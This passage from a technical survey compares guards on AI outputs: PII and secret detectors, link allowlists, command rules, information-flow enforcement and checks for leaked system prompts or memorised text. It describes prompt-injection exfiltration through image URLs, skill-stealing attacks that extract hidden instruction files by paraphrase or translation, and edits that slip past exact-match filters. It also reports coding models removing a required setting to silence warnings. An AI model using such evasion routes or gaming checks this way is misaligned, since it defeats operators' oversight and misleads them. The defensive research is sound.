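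The false dates made up more than three-quarters of Presidio's false alarms. By the study's counts, switching off the date detector would have raised precision from 25% to about 60%, while missing at most three real dates. An operator can therefore remove many false alarms by not searching for things that rarely appear in its outputs or do little harm when they do.

The misses in these lessons were mostly names, and they often depended on small details of typing. In examples that Zhou and colleagues modelled on real misses, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and found "Alex" only when a comma followed it. A pattern check can still miss names after a trained model is added, particularly in casual messages.

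Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, raised far fewer false alarms. Given a note saying which messages were mathematical, it had a precision of 89% and raised only 16 false alarms for dates. Its recall was 76%, about the same as Presidio's. Both recall figures may be too high. The tutoring company had already removed the personal details it could find, using a system based on Presidio, and a language model then reviewed the results and filled the gaps with invented details. If both of these steps overlooked a name, failing to detect it in the test didn't lower either recall figure.

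### Tests on passwords and keys

Programmers use secret scanners to search their code for passwords and keys, mostly with regular expressions and entropy checks. A coding assistant can repeat any key in the files it reads, so checking its outputs for secrets is much the same task.

Broad patterns produce many false alarms here as well. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) uses SecretBench, a collection whose creators ran 761 regular expressions over 818 public code repositories and checked every match by hand. Of 97,479 matches, 15,084 were real secrets, a precision of about 15%. The rest included dummy passwords and placeholders. Nobody can calculate the expressions' recall from SecretBench, because it contains only secrets that at least one of them matched.

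Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, comes closer to measuring recall. During an authorised security test, Gorijala gathered 194 real credentials from the code that one organisation's websites send to visitors' browsers. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted most of them, GPT-5.5 checked its work, and human analysts added 27 that the scanners had missed. Nine scanners then searched the same code:

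| Scanner | Credentials found, out of 194 | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter (Gorijala's own) | 151 | 77.8% | 24 | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 8 | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 1,402 | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 89 | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 11 | 78.4% |
| Each of the other four | 2 to 12 | 1.0% to 6.2% | 0 to 8 | 46.7% to 100% |

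All nine scanners missed the analysts' 27 additions, which were 13.9% of the total.

TruffleHog found credentials far more reliably when they had a distinctive format. It found 57 of the 67 credentials of three such types: Google API keys, JSON web tokens (signed tokens that begin with "eyJ") and client secrets for Microsoft's Azure cloud, which contain tildes. It found none of the 54 keys that the websites exposed for another Azure service, even though Gorijala had given it a rule for their format. Those keys are 32 hexadecimal characters with no prefix, much like GitHub's old tokens.

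Flagging everything that looks like a key produces many false alarms, because website code is full of hashes and internal identifiers in the same format. SecretFinder raised about 22 false alarms for every real credential it found.

Rules written for the keys an organisation uses can improve recall a great deal. On a subset of 129 credentials, adding six rules for the most common formats raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. But Gorijala chose those formats by looking at the test data and used the same rules in the main comparison, so a company that hasn't studied its own keys would probably get recall below 36.6%.

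The score for SecretSifter deserves more caution. Gorijala developed the tool, although its rules were public before the test data existed. The breakdown by credential type also lists 189 finds for it, not 151. The paper attributes the difference to credentials with more than one label, but the totals for the types add up to exactly 194, which leaves no room for double counting. All the data came from a single organisation that relied heavily on Azure, so the ranking could differ for another company's keys.

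### Why the results disagree

Presidio's recall ranged from 23% to 100% in the three studies of personal data, largely because they asked it to do different things:

| | Yashwant and colleagues | Vats and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 invented CVs with one layout | 1,000 invented records in 25 languages | 1,000 mathematics lessons |
| Details to find | Nine per CV, mostly names and contact details | 51 types, including beliefs and health | 17 types, mostly names in practice |
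| What counted as a hit | The detail no longer appeared in the cleaned text | Any overlap with the detail, under the right type | The flagged text matched the detail |
| Presidio's recall | 100% | 23%, for details in full | 75% |

A detector's score depends on how a hit is defined. If a detector labels a phone number as a bank account number, it counts as a success in the CV test because the number has been removed, but Vats and colleagues count it as a miss. They do give credit for finding part of a detail. Scored this way, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small trained detector, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.51. When Vats and colleagues required exact boundaries, its score fell to 0.17.

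People also disagree about what a detector should find. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) combined 77 public datasets to build a detector at Cisco, but the datasets had conflicting labels. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel all the data. They then used the result to train a model with 141 million parameters, which is very small for a language model.

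Under Hsu and Berlin's definitions, an email address counts on its format alone, but an ambiguous number needs context. The definitions exclude "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", although the number passes the Luhn check for card numbers, and include "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456", although that number fails it. A guard that ran the checksum first would reverse both results. Hsu and Berlin leave the checksum to a later step so that an operator can still review mistyped or partly masked numbers.

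One of the public datasets, AI4Privacy, had much looser standards. It labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. For five types of identifier, including passport and social security numbers, Hsu and Berlin searched the texts for words that name the type. They found such words in 54.2% of the examples accepted under both sets of labels, but in only 0.24% of those accepted under AI4Privacy's labels alone.

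The Cisco detector found 92% of the social security numbers in AI4Privacy with the new labels and 24% with the original labels, although the texts and the detector's answers were identical. The advertised recall of two products could easily differ because their tests defined a social security number differently.

Some of the new labels may be wrong. Hsu and Berlin asked two other language models to review a sample of the examples they had removed, and the models agreed with only 68% and 72% of the removals. One disputed example was 756.0754.6599.08, which has the format of a Swiss social security number. That format is distinctive enough to be evidence by itself, so a rule that requires context for every number will miss some that a good pattern would catch.

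The detector's results still suggest that a small trained model can use context with little computation. It took a median of 20 milliseconds per text on a workstation graphics processor. Hsu and Berlin set its thresholds so that, for each type of identifier, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. With those thresholds, it found 98% of the card numbers in AI4Privacy under the new labels. It did much worse in some languages. Of the card, social security and tax numbers included in both sets of labels, it found 99% in German but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

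Card numbers are rare in ordinary conversations, so even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, many of the alarms could be false. An operator might accept false alarms if the guard only masks the number, or have a slower judge confirm each match before the guard blocks anything.

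## Which links, code and commands can be checked by rule?

Links, code and commands suit rules because a program has to be able to read them. Software can parse them into labelled parts, such as the website in a link or the recipient of a payment, and check each part separately. A company can also often list every tool its agent may use and every website it may contact, whereas it can't list every acceptable sentence a chatbot might write. A guard with such a list rejects everything else, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

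### Schemas and escaping

A schema describes the format a program expects. For a refund, it might require an eight-digit order number, an amount of up to £200 and one of three reason codes. The guard rejects any output that doesn't fit, so the payment software never receives a refund request with no amount or with a reason code that isn't on the list. But a £150 refund to the wrong customer still fits the schema. Anthropic applies the same logic in the manual for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can write a rule that blocks a tool call because of one parameter's value, but they can't write one that approves a call on that basis, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe.

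Escaping stops scripts in a chatbot's answer from running on a web page. In HTML, the character "<" opens an instruction to the browser. Escaping replaces it with a code that the browser displays as an ordinary character, so the script appears on the screen as text. The guard doesn't have to identify malicious scripts, but it must use the right method for each part of a page, because link addresses and JavaScript have their own special characters. Escaping also leaves the message unchanged, so readers can still see advice to phone a fraudster.

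Chat applications often can't escape everything, because their users want working links and images. Images can leak data because a browser loads an image by requesting its address, which can contain text from the conversation. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The trackr.live security blog post *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues for checking the outgoing request instead of the prompt, because people can phrase an instruction in endless ways but an application fetches from relatively few places. Microsoft took this approach with Bing Chat in May 2023 by sending browsers a setting that generally stopped them from loading images, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

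### Where a link may lead

If all of an agent's traffic passes through an allowlist of websites, the agent can connect only to approved names, but the allowlist doesn't control what the agent sends there. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes an allowlist for Claude Code that checks the name of the requested site and doesn't read encrypted traffic. The manual warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let private data out. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so an agent could send a file to an attacker's page there and the allowlist would permit it.

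OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two more reasons not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to an approved site can lead to an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

ChatGPT can load a link automatically if OpenAI's web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler records public pages without access to users' conversations, so an address it recorded before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address hasn't been recorded, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. This lookup avoids the harder task of judging whether any part of the address is private.

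OpenAI promises only that this stops an agent from quietly leaking data through the address itself. The page's content could still be false or malicious. The blog Embrace The Red calls the change a significant improvement but says an agent can still leak small amounts of information through which public pages it loads. It suggests limiting repeat visits to the same address. It also warns that developers must use the check everywhere, since OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

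### Packages that exist

Programmers build software from packages, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names, upload malware under it and wait for people to install it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist. A guard can find these by looking up each name, but this is a misleading safety check. It flags a name while nobody has registered it, when trying to install the package would just fail, and passes the name once an attacker registers it.

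This doesn't seem to happen often. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the other registered names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of the models' 823 package recommendations as suspicious. About half of the flagged names were on PyPI, so an existence check would have passed them. They weren't all malicious, since one of them, "taskgraph", belongs to Mozilla.

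The lookup can also raise false alarms. Python code often imports a package under a name that differs from its registry name. For example, "import skimage" correctly imports scikit-image. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such imports as invented packages and used an outdated package list. Fixing these and some smaller errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

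A company can get a stronger guarantee by allowing only packages and versions it has reviewed. Someone then has to review each new one, and the guarantee is only as good as that review.

### Flaws in generated code

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. For example, a rule might flag every database query that includes unchecked text from a user. Such a rule can reliably find the pattern it describes, but code without any flagged patterns may still be insecure.

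*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares two static analyzers with human review of 1,080 code samples from GPT-4o. Trained reviewers checked each sample for one particular weakness and found it in 39% of them. Semgrep, which matches patterns in the structure of code, caught 54% of the vulnerable samples, and 52% of its alarms were correct. CodeQL, which can also trace how data moves through a program, caught 34%, and 67% of its alarms were correct. If samples were flagged at random, 39% of the alarms would be correct, so an alarm from either tool is some evidence of a weakness, but neither tool comes close to certifying code as safe.

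A scanner's overall rate can be close to correct even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%, but only 65% of its individual verdicts were right.

These tools do much worse on some tests. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Semgrep and a similar tool, Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs in one benchmark. Many of the weaknesses in that benchmark have no pattern to match. Such rules typically overlook a missing permission check, because the problem is code that isn't there.

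A rule can also flag something the program needs. In another benchmark, the specification required a server to accept outside connections, which Semgrep flags as risky. When the researchers passed this warning to the models writing the code, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases and made the server unreachable, even though the prompt told them to put the task first.

Code that no longer triggers warnings may still be insecure. On tasks chosen to suit static analysis, giving models the tools' findings significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. An independent judge, validated against human labels, found a significant security improvement in only two of them.

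A learned judge may classify code more accurately than static tools. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small fine-tuned model classified 95.5% of one dataset correctly, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL. The model also beat the static tools on 142 human-labelled samples. Its lead could shrink on code unlike its training data.

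### Commands and the tools that run them

Coding agents work largely through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Claude Code lets users allow or block commands by pattern. It splits joined commands into parts and runs them without asking only if every part is allowed. A blocking rule applies if any part matches, even one nested inside another command. Claude Code enforces these rules rather than the model, so instructions that mislead the model can't change them.

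The same action can be written in several ways. Anthropic warns that a blocking rule covers the usual form but isn't a security boundary around the program. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly describe such patterns as protection against accidents, and add that rules on tool calls don't govern the programs those calls start. An agent allowed to run a project's tests can therefore run whatever code the tests contain.

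A sandbox deals with this better, because the operating system limits which files and sites a program can reach, no matter how the agent wrote the command. The limits also apply to any programs it starts.

Another option is to remove tools that a task doesn't need. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a system that does this and also checks each tool call. In a trial of 500 tasks, it blocked all 70 attempts to run shell commands. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material such as emails, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Presumably the attackers could often use tools that the task itself required, such as sending email.

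### How far can more rules go?

Yang's AgentTrust, from June 2026, tests whether writing more rules can replace a judge. It divides dangerous actions into lexical and semantic threats. A lexical threat contains a fixed string that identifies it as dangerous, such as a command to delete every file on a computer. A semantic threat looks like a harmless action but differs in its destination, content or purpose.

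AgentTrust starts with 170 rules. They gave the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 actions similar to those they were designed for, but on only 48% of 189 more realistic actions. Of these, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. A second annotator who hadn't seen the original labels largely agreed with them.

Yang then wrote extra rules for cloud services and related software, using separate examples of the same kinds of threat. This raised accuracy on the 189 held-out actions to 56%:

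| Category | Yang's label | Original rules | With extra rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that keep an attacker's access | Lexical | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and settings | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Automated building and deployment | Semantic | 36% | 48% | 96% |
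| Software supply chain | Semantic | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring (observability) | Semantic | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Data and databases | Semantic | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All | | 48% | 56% | 85% |

Yang calls this a "negative proof" that rules can't handle semantic threats, citing the three categories that didn't improve. But two other categories labelled semantic, network traffic and deployment, improved by 13 and 12 percentage points. The extra rules also cut missed dangerous actions from 52.9% to 33.3% without raising the false-positive rate, a larger gain than the accuracy figures show.

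In the experiment, one author's attempt left three categories unchanged, but another attempt might change them. The categories average only about 24 actions each, so one verdict typically changes a score by about four points.

The judges still did far better than the rules. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same 189 actions. Yang writes that four judges reached this range but lists only these three in the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.7%. A DeepSeek model scored 69.8% and wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless actions, more than the rules did.

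Yang also combined the two methods. The rules give the first verdict, and the judge can only make it stricter, and only if its stated confidence passes a threshold. On the 630 familiar actions, the best version compared with the rules as follows:

| | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Rules with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

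On the 189 less familiar actions, this arrangement scored about 78%, below the best judges working alone. The judge could add warnings but not remove the rules' false alarms. Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand, and they differed between companies' models.

AgentTrust can also learn from its judge. When the judge finds a new threat with a fixed form, the system turns it into a rule. For semantic threats, it stores past verdicts as examples. Reusing the verdict on the most similar past action was right only about 58% of the time, because harmful and harmless actions were so similar. Showing the stored examples to the judge raised its accuracy from 70% to 84% when the system stored only verdicts on which two judges had agreed, but only to 72% without that restriction.

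In a simulation of 45,000 actions, these changes reduced the share of actions needing a judge from 50% to 44%, and the system never blocked a harmless action outright. But the simulation reused verdicts Yang had already measured, so the 45,000 actions weren't independent tests. Yang is the only author, and all the data came from curated collections rather than live traffic. The large gap between rules and judges on unfamiliar actions is probably real, but the exact figures may differ in a working system.

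### Rules that use more than the text

The argument from surface twins applies only when the check sees identical information in both cases. Many of Yang's examples don't meet that condition. In one, an agent sends either usage statistics to its own company or stolen passwords to an attacker. Because the destinations differ, an allowlist could tell the two cases apart, although it couldn't stop an attacker from misusing an approved site.

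A rule can also use facts from outside the command, such as where the data came from and who may receive it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a system called FORGE that does this. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document and a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that could have influenced each one. A rule then blocks any outgoing email that could depend on both untrusted and confidential material. The rule doesn't depend on the email's wording, so it still applies if the agent rephrases the secret.

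*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes two similar designs from 2025. CaMeL keeps outside data from controlling which steps an agent takes, and Fides labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a third design, ARM, which enforces its rules without a language model because an attacker who could mislead the agent might also mislead a judge built on the same model. ARM's lookups take less than a millisecond.

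In a small test of FORGE, an agent with only a written warning against leaks sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials, but sent none with FORGE. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent reduced the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

This protection made the agent less useful even when there was no attack. The agent completed 83.7% of its tasks with the repeated request alone but only 62.5% with FORGE added. A stricter policy on the flow of information lowered completion to 33.2% for about the same security. One likely reason is that a language model's output could depend on anything in its conversation, so FORGE treats it as depending on everything. A single untrusted web page can then restrict what the agent may do. *Data Flow Control* (2026) makes a related criticism of designs that simply restrict an agent's access to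 tools or data, which also block safe actions because they don't track where the data goes.

Rules about permitted actions don't always make an agent less useful. Palumbo and colleagues also turned an airline's written policies into rules, such as which bookings a customer could cancel, and the agents' average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake.

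FORGE guarantees that no action its policy forbids will run, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the record of events is accurate. If an engineer adds a second email tool and forgets to connect it to the monitor, the guarantee doesn't cover emails sent with that tool. The policy can also be wrong, particularly if a language model translated it from ordinary English, and FORGE will then enforce the mistake.

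## Can known text still be recognised after it has been paraphrased?

FORGE can keep a confidential memo out of an email without checking the email's text, but that approach doesn't suit a chatbot that needs confidential text to do its job. A system prompt influences everything the chatbot writes, so a rule against any output that depends on the prompt would block every reply. Instead, the guard has to check whether the text of each reply reveals too much of the prompt.

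The operator holds the original text, so it can compare each output with it. The original might be a confidential document, a system prompt, or a book that the model memorised in training. Software can find exact copies with little computation. Copies with small changes take more work to find, and every method that compares wording can miss a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

### Counting shared runs of words

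Software that looks for copied text usually compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Suppose the factory memo contains the 12-word sentence "The company will close its Leeds plant in May and cut jobs", which has eight runs of five words. If the model replaces word 6, "Leeds", with "Yorkshire", three runs still match: "The company will close its", "plant in May and cut" and "in May and cut jobs". A guard that needs only one match would still catch the sentence. If the model instead changes word 5 from "its" to "the" and word 10 from "and" to "then", no runs match, although the sentence reveals the same information.

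A passage of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 runs of *n* consecutive words, and changing every *n*th word breaks all of them. Random changes break fewer. If each word has an independent one in ten chance of changing, a five-word run survives 59% of the time, a ten-word run 35% and a twenty-word run 12%. On average, a 100-word passage would still contain about 57 matching five-word runs, 32 ten-word runs or 10 twenty-word runs. N-gram matching therefore works well on long passages with random edits, but badly on short passages or those with evenly spaced edits.

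A guard can store hashes of the runs instead of the runs themselves, and a fingerprint keeps only a selection of those hashes. One method, MinHash, applies many hash functions to all the runs in a text and keeps the lowest value from each function. The share of these values that two texts have in common estimates how much their sets of runs overlap. Moving paragraphs around makes little difference to the result, but a fingerprint of a whole document can easily miss one copied sentence.

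A Bloom filter stores a very long list of runs in little space. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add a run, the software applies several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it applies the same functions and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the run isn't on the list. If all are 1, the run is probably on the list, but other runs may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a listed run but sometimes flags an unlisted one. For *N* runs and a false-positive rate *p*, it needs −*N* ln *p* / (ln 2)² bits, which is about 9.6 bits per run at a rate of 1%, however long the runs are.

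### A filter that blocked every listed run

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, tested what happens when a model can't copy exactly. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 800 GB text dataset. They built a 1.6 GB Bloom filter that stores runs of ten tokens occurring at least ten times in the Pile. Their method, MemFree decoding, checks each token before the model adds it to the output. If the token would complete a stored run, the model chooses another.

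The filter stopped nearly all exact copying. Given the openings of passages from the Pile, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 continuations exactly without the filter and only four with it. Those four were too rare in the Pile to be on the filter's list.

MemFree blocks a token only when it would complete a ten-token run of memorised text, but near-copies still appeared. The model would misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then continue with the memorised text. MemFree's design makes this likely because one small change every ten tokens can be enough to avoid a match. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass.

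To estimate how much exact matching misses, Ippolito and colleagues also scored unfiltered outputs with BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. When they counted outputs scoring above 0.75 as memorised, instead of only exact copies, measured memorisation rose by up to a factor of two. They chose this threshold by looking at examples and warn that it may overcount or undercount memorisation. Because the outputs were generated without the MemFree filter, the increase doesn't show how much memorised text got past it.

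In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Copilot still produced well-known text with altered spelling, capitals or spacing, even when users weren't trying to evade the filter.

Ten tokens is also short enough to catch harmless text. One run that matched MemFree's filter was the name of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 followed by "and the Internal", which a legal assistant might need to write often. The problem is worse in languages whose words the model's tokeniser splits into many pieces, because ten tokens may cover only a few words. In one Russian dataset, 43% of the ten-token runs in the reference answers matched the filter, compared with 1% to 5% in most of the English datasets.

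With a false-positive rate of 1% per run, a reply containing 200 runs has an 87% chance of at least one false match. MemFree only has to change a token when this happens, but a guard that blocks whole replies should require several matches or check any match against the original text.

### Allowing for small changes

Edit distance handles small changes better. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counted in words, the memo sentence with words 5 and 10 changed is two edits away from the original, so a guard that allows three edits would catch it. But moving "in May" to the start of the sentence takes four edits, so the guard would miss it even though all the words are the same. Calculating edit distance is also much slower than looking up a hash, so it makes sense to find likely passages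 with short n-grams first and then compare only those.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how many copies an exact comparison would miss. They gave models 50 tokens of known training text and estimated the probability that the models would produce the next 50 tokens, either exactly or with up to five edits. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

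For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% of Wikipedia passages could be extracted word for word, and 2.57% when edits were allowed. The rates stayed close to zero for articles written after the model's training, so the looser test's matches weren't just coincidences. The method can miss some near-copies, so both figures are minimums.

When Llama 2 70B was tested on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 of the 4,324 extractable passages counted as extractable only when the test allowed edits. In 1,289 of those, the model could not have produced the exact text under the sampling settings used. Many of the differences were tiny, which makes this less of a problem for exact matching. A typical one was an extra space after a dash, which normalisation would remove. Others involved spelling or small changes in syntax, and normalisation would miss many of those.

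Language models can reproduce long passages of a book almost word for word. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguard (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long, nearly exact stretches, so any output filters the two services had at the time let most of the book through. Most of their experiments, which covered 11 copyrighted books and four models, recovered no more than 10% of the text, and newer models may behave differently.

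A text may infringe copyright without closely matching the original's wording. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) quotes a US ruling that infringement also includes imitation with changes that disguise the copying. A story could therefore infringe by borrowing characters and events, even if it shares few runs of words with the original.

Methods that reduce exact copying do less to prevent non-literal copying. *ParaPO* (2025) trains models not to repeat their training data word for word. On the CopyBench benchmark, this reduced literal copying but had a limited effect on borrowed events and characters. *ISACL* (2025) used the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B to detect copying, and was less accurate on paraphrase than on literal copies.

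### Comparing meanings instead of words

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model calculates to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software usually compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Changing a few words or reordering a sentence usually alters the embedding only slightly.

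How well this works depends on the kind of rewording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, studied hidden instruction files called skills, which tell an AI agent how to do a particular task. They got an agent to disclose one of these files in different words or in Chinese, using 12 kinds of request, and compared the results with the original:

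| Measure | Reworded | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an exact copy of the file | Never, for 11 of the 12 kinds of request | Never, for 11 of the 12 kinds of request |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 58% to 79% | 17% to 23% |
| Embedding similarity | 90% to 96% | 28% to 39% |
| Leakage score from GPT-5.4, shown the file | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The reworded versions kept much of the original wording, and their embeddings were very close to the original's. The translations scored low on every measure except the judge's. Of the four measures, only the judge's could measure how complete the translations were, so the study has no independent check on that score. The judge did at least recognise the Chinese text as a leak.

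Exact matching of a whole file can fail even when no one has asked for rewording. In such a test by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex never scored an exact match, yet some replies had more than 99% word overlap. They attribute most of this to encoding errors in the output. An operator testing only for exact copies would have concluded that the file was safe.

In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) tested an embedding filter built on a model trained mainly on English, and explain that it could pass a French translation of an English system prompt as safe. A multilingual embedding model should help. The guard could also translate each reply into the language of the protected text before comparing them, but this takes time and the translation may contain mistakes.

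Translation can also hide the fact that a model has trained on a test's questions. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four models on Arabic translations of a test's questions. All four then did better on the English original, but two detection methods designed around English text mostly failed to detect this training.

Some operators paraphrase private documents before giving them to the model, so that it can't copy the originals. In *KFS-RAG*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked a document retrieval system with and without this protection. Paraphrasing lowered the leaked text's word overlap with the originals from 0.75 to 0.17, but its semantic similarity fell only from 0.92 to 0.71. Much of the meaning probably still leaked, and an n-gram guard would have more difficulty detecting the leak.

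### Why similar text isn't always a leak

In the experiment that produced a semantic similarity of 0.71, replies that consisted of a single keyword or phrase still scored 0.42, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of the content leaked. When Jiang and colleagues attacked an unprotected Llama model, its replies had an average similarity of 91.0 out of 100 to the hidden system prompt. The same attacks produced replies with a similarity of 73.2 when the model had no system prompt to leak. An operator therefore has to measure the scores of harmless replies before choosing a threshold, and again after changing the embedding model.

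Lowering the similarity threshold catches looser paraphrases but also flags more replies that are merely about the same subject. For example, a shop's chatbot might have a confidential memo about refunds and often answer customers' questions about refunds. Those answers will resemble the memo more than a reply about opening hours does, even if they reveal nothing confidential.

Choosing *n* involves the same trade-off. Short runs survive more editing but also appear in unrelated texts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) notes that even a model that copies nothing will share some wording with any given text, and its near-copy measures count only ROUGE scores above 0.4. Longer runs can also match by accident if they are boilerplate. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models on four books published after the models were trained. The models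 couldn't have memorised these books, but the test still found matches for copyright notices and popular quotations.

An operator can deal with boilerplate by removing from its list any run that also appears in public text, since the useful runs for a confidential memo are those that appear nowhere else. This is roughly the opposite of MemFree's approach, which kept the most repeated runs because models are most likely to memorise those.

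Removing shared phrases helps less when two texts deal with the same problem. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) studied a language model that plays two roles, a proposer and a verifier, each with private notes. In one version, the verifier could not directly see the proposer's notes, yet counting shared runs of four indicated leakage in 84% of cases. Most of the overlap arose because both roles independently worked out the same equations and facts.

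Lorup then ignored any run of text that had appeared in the problem or in the proposer's public statements. The overlap test now indicated leakage in 54% of cases, compared with 64% when the verifier could read the notes. This 10-point gap is too small to be much use to a guard.

Planting random strings in the notes didn't help either. The verifier repeated none of them in either version, even when it could read them. So if an operator hides a marker in a confidential document, the marker's absence from the output doesn't show that the document is safe.

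A different test worked better. Lorup replaced one role's notes with notes from another problem and measured whether the other role's text became less likely. It did in 54.4% of cases when the roles could read each other's notes, and in 13.6% when they had no direct access. Without direct access, replacing the proposer's notes made the verifier's text less likely in 25.3% of cases, while replacing the verifier's notes made the proposer's text less likely in only 2.0%. The 25.3% isn't all error, because the proposer's notes could still influence the verifier through the proposer's public statements. The results come from one small model family, but it seems sound to test whether the protected text made the output more likely, instead of whether the two look alike.

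Jiang and colleagues had already used likelihoods in a guard for system prompts. Their test calculates the average log-probability of a reply's tokens, given the system prompt *p*, the user's query *q* and the tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on that came before:

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*r*ᵢ | *p*, *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

The operator first collects values of *M* for replies written with and without the system prompt. The guard then checks which group a new reply fits better. If the reply seems to reveal the prompt, the model writes another using a harmless dummy prompt. Under attack, the protected Llama model's replies had an average similarity of 73.1 to the hidden prompt, almost the same as when there was no prompt to leak.

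This needs the probability of every token in the reply, which many commercial services don't provide. The experiments also used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A reply written with the dummy prompt may ignore instructions the operator wanted followed, so stricter settings protect the prompt better but make the chatbot less useful.

### Showing a judge the protected text

A judge that can read the original is most useful for translations, summaries and loose paraphrases such as "Leeds has until spring".

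Wang and colleagues built a guard that removes a reply if the judge's leakage score is at least 0.60 or its word overlap with the protected file is at least 0.80. No exact copy got past it in the main experiment, and it raised no false alarms on replies to harmless requests about the same skill. The average leakage score fell from 0.91 to 0.05 for the simplest attacks and from 0.81 to 0.39 for the hardest.

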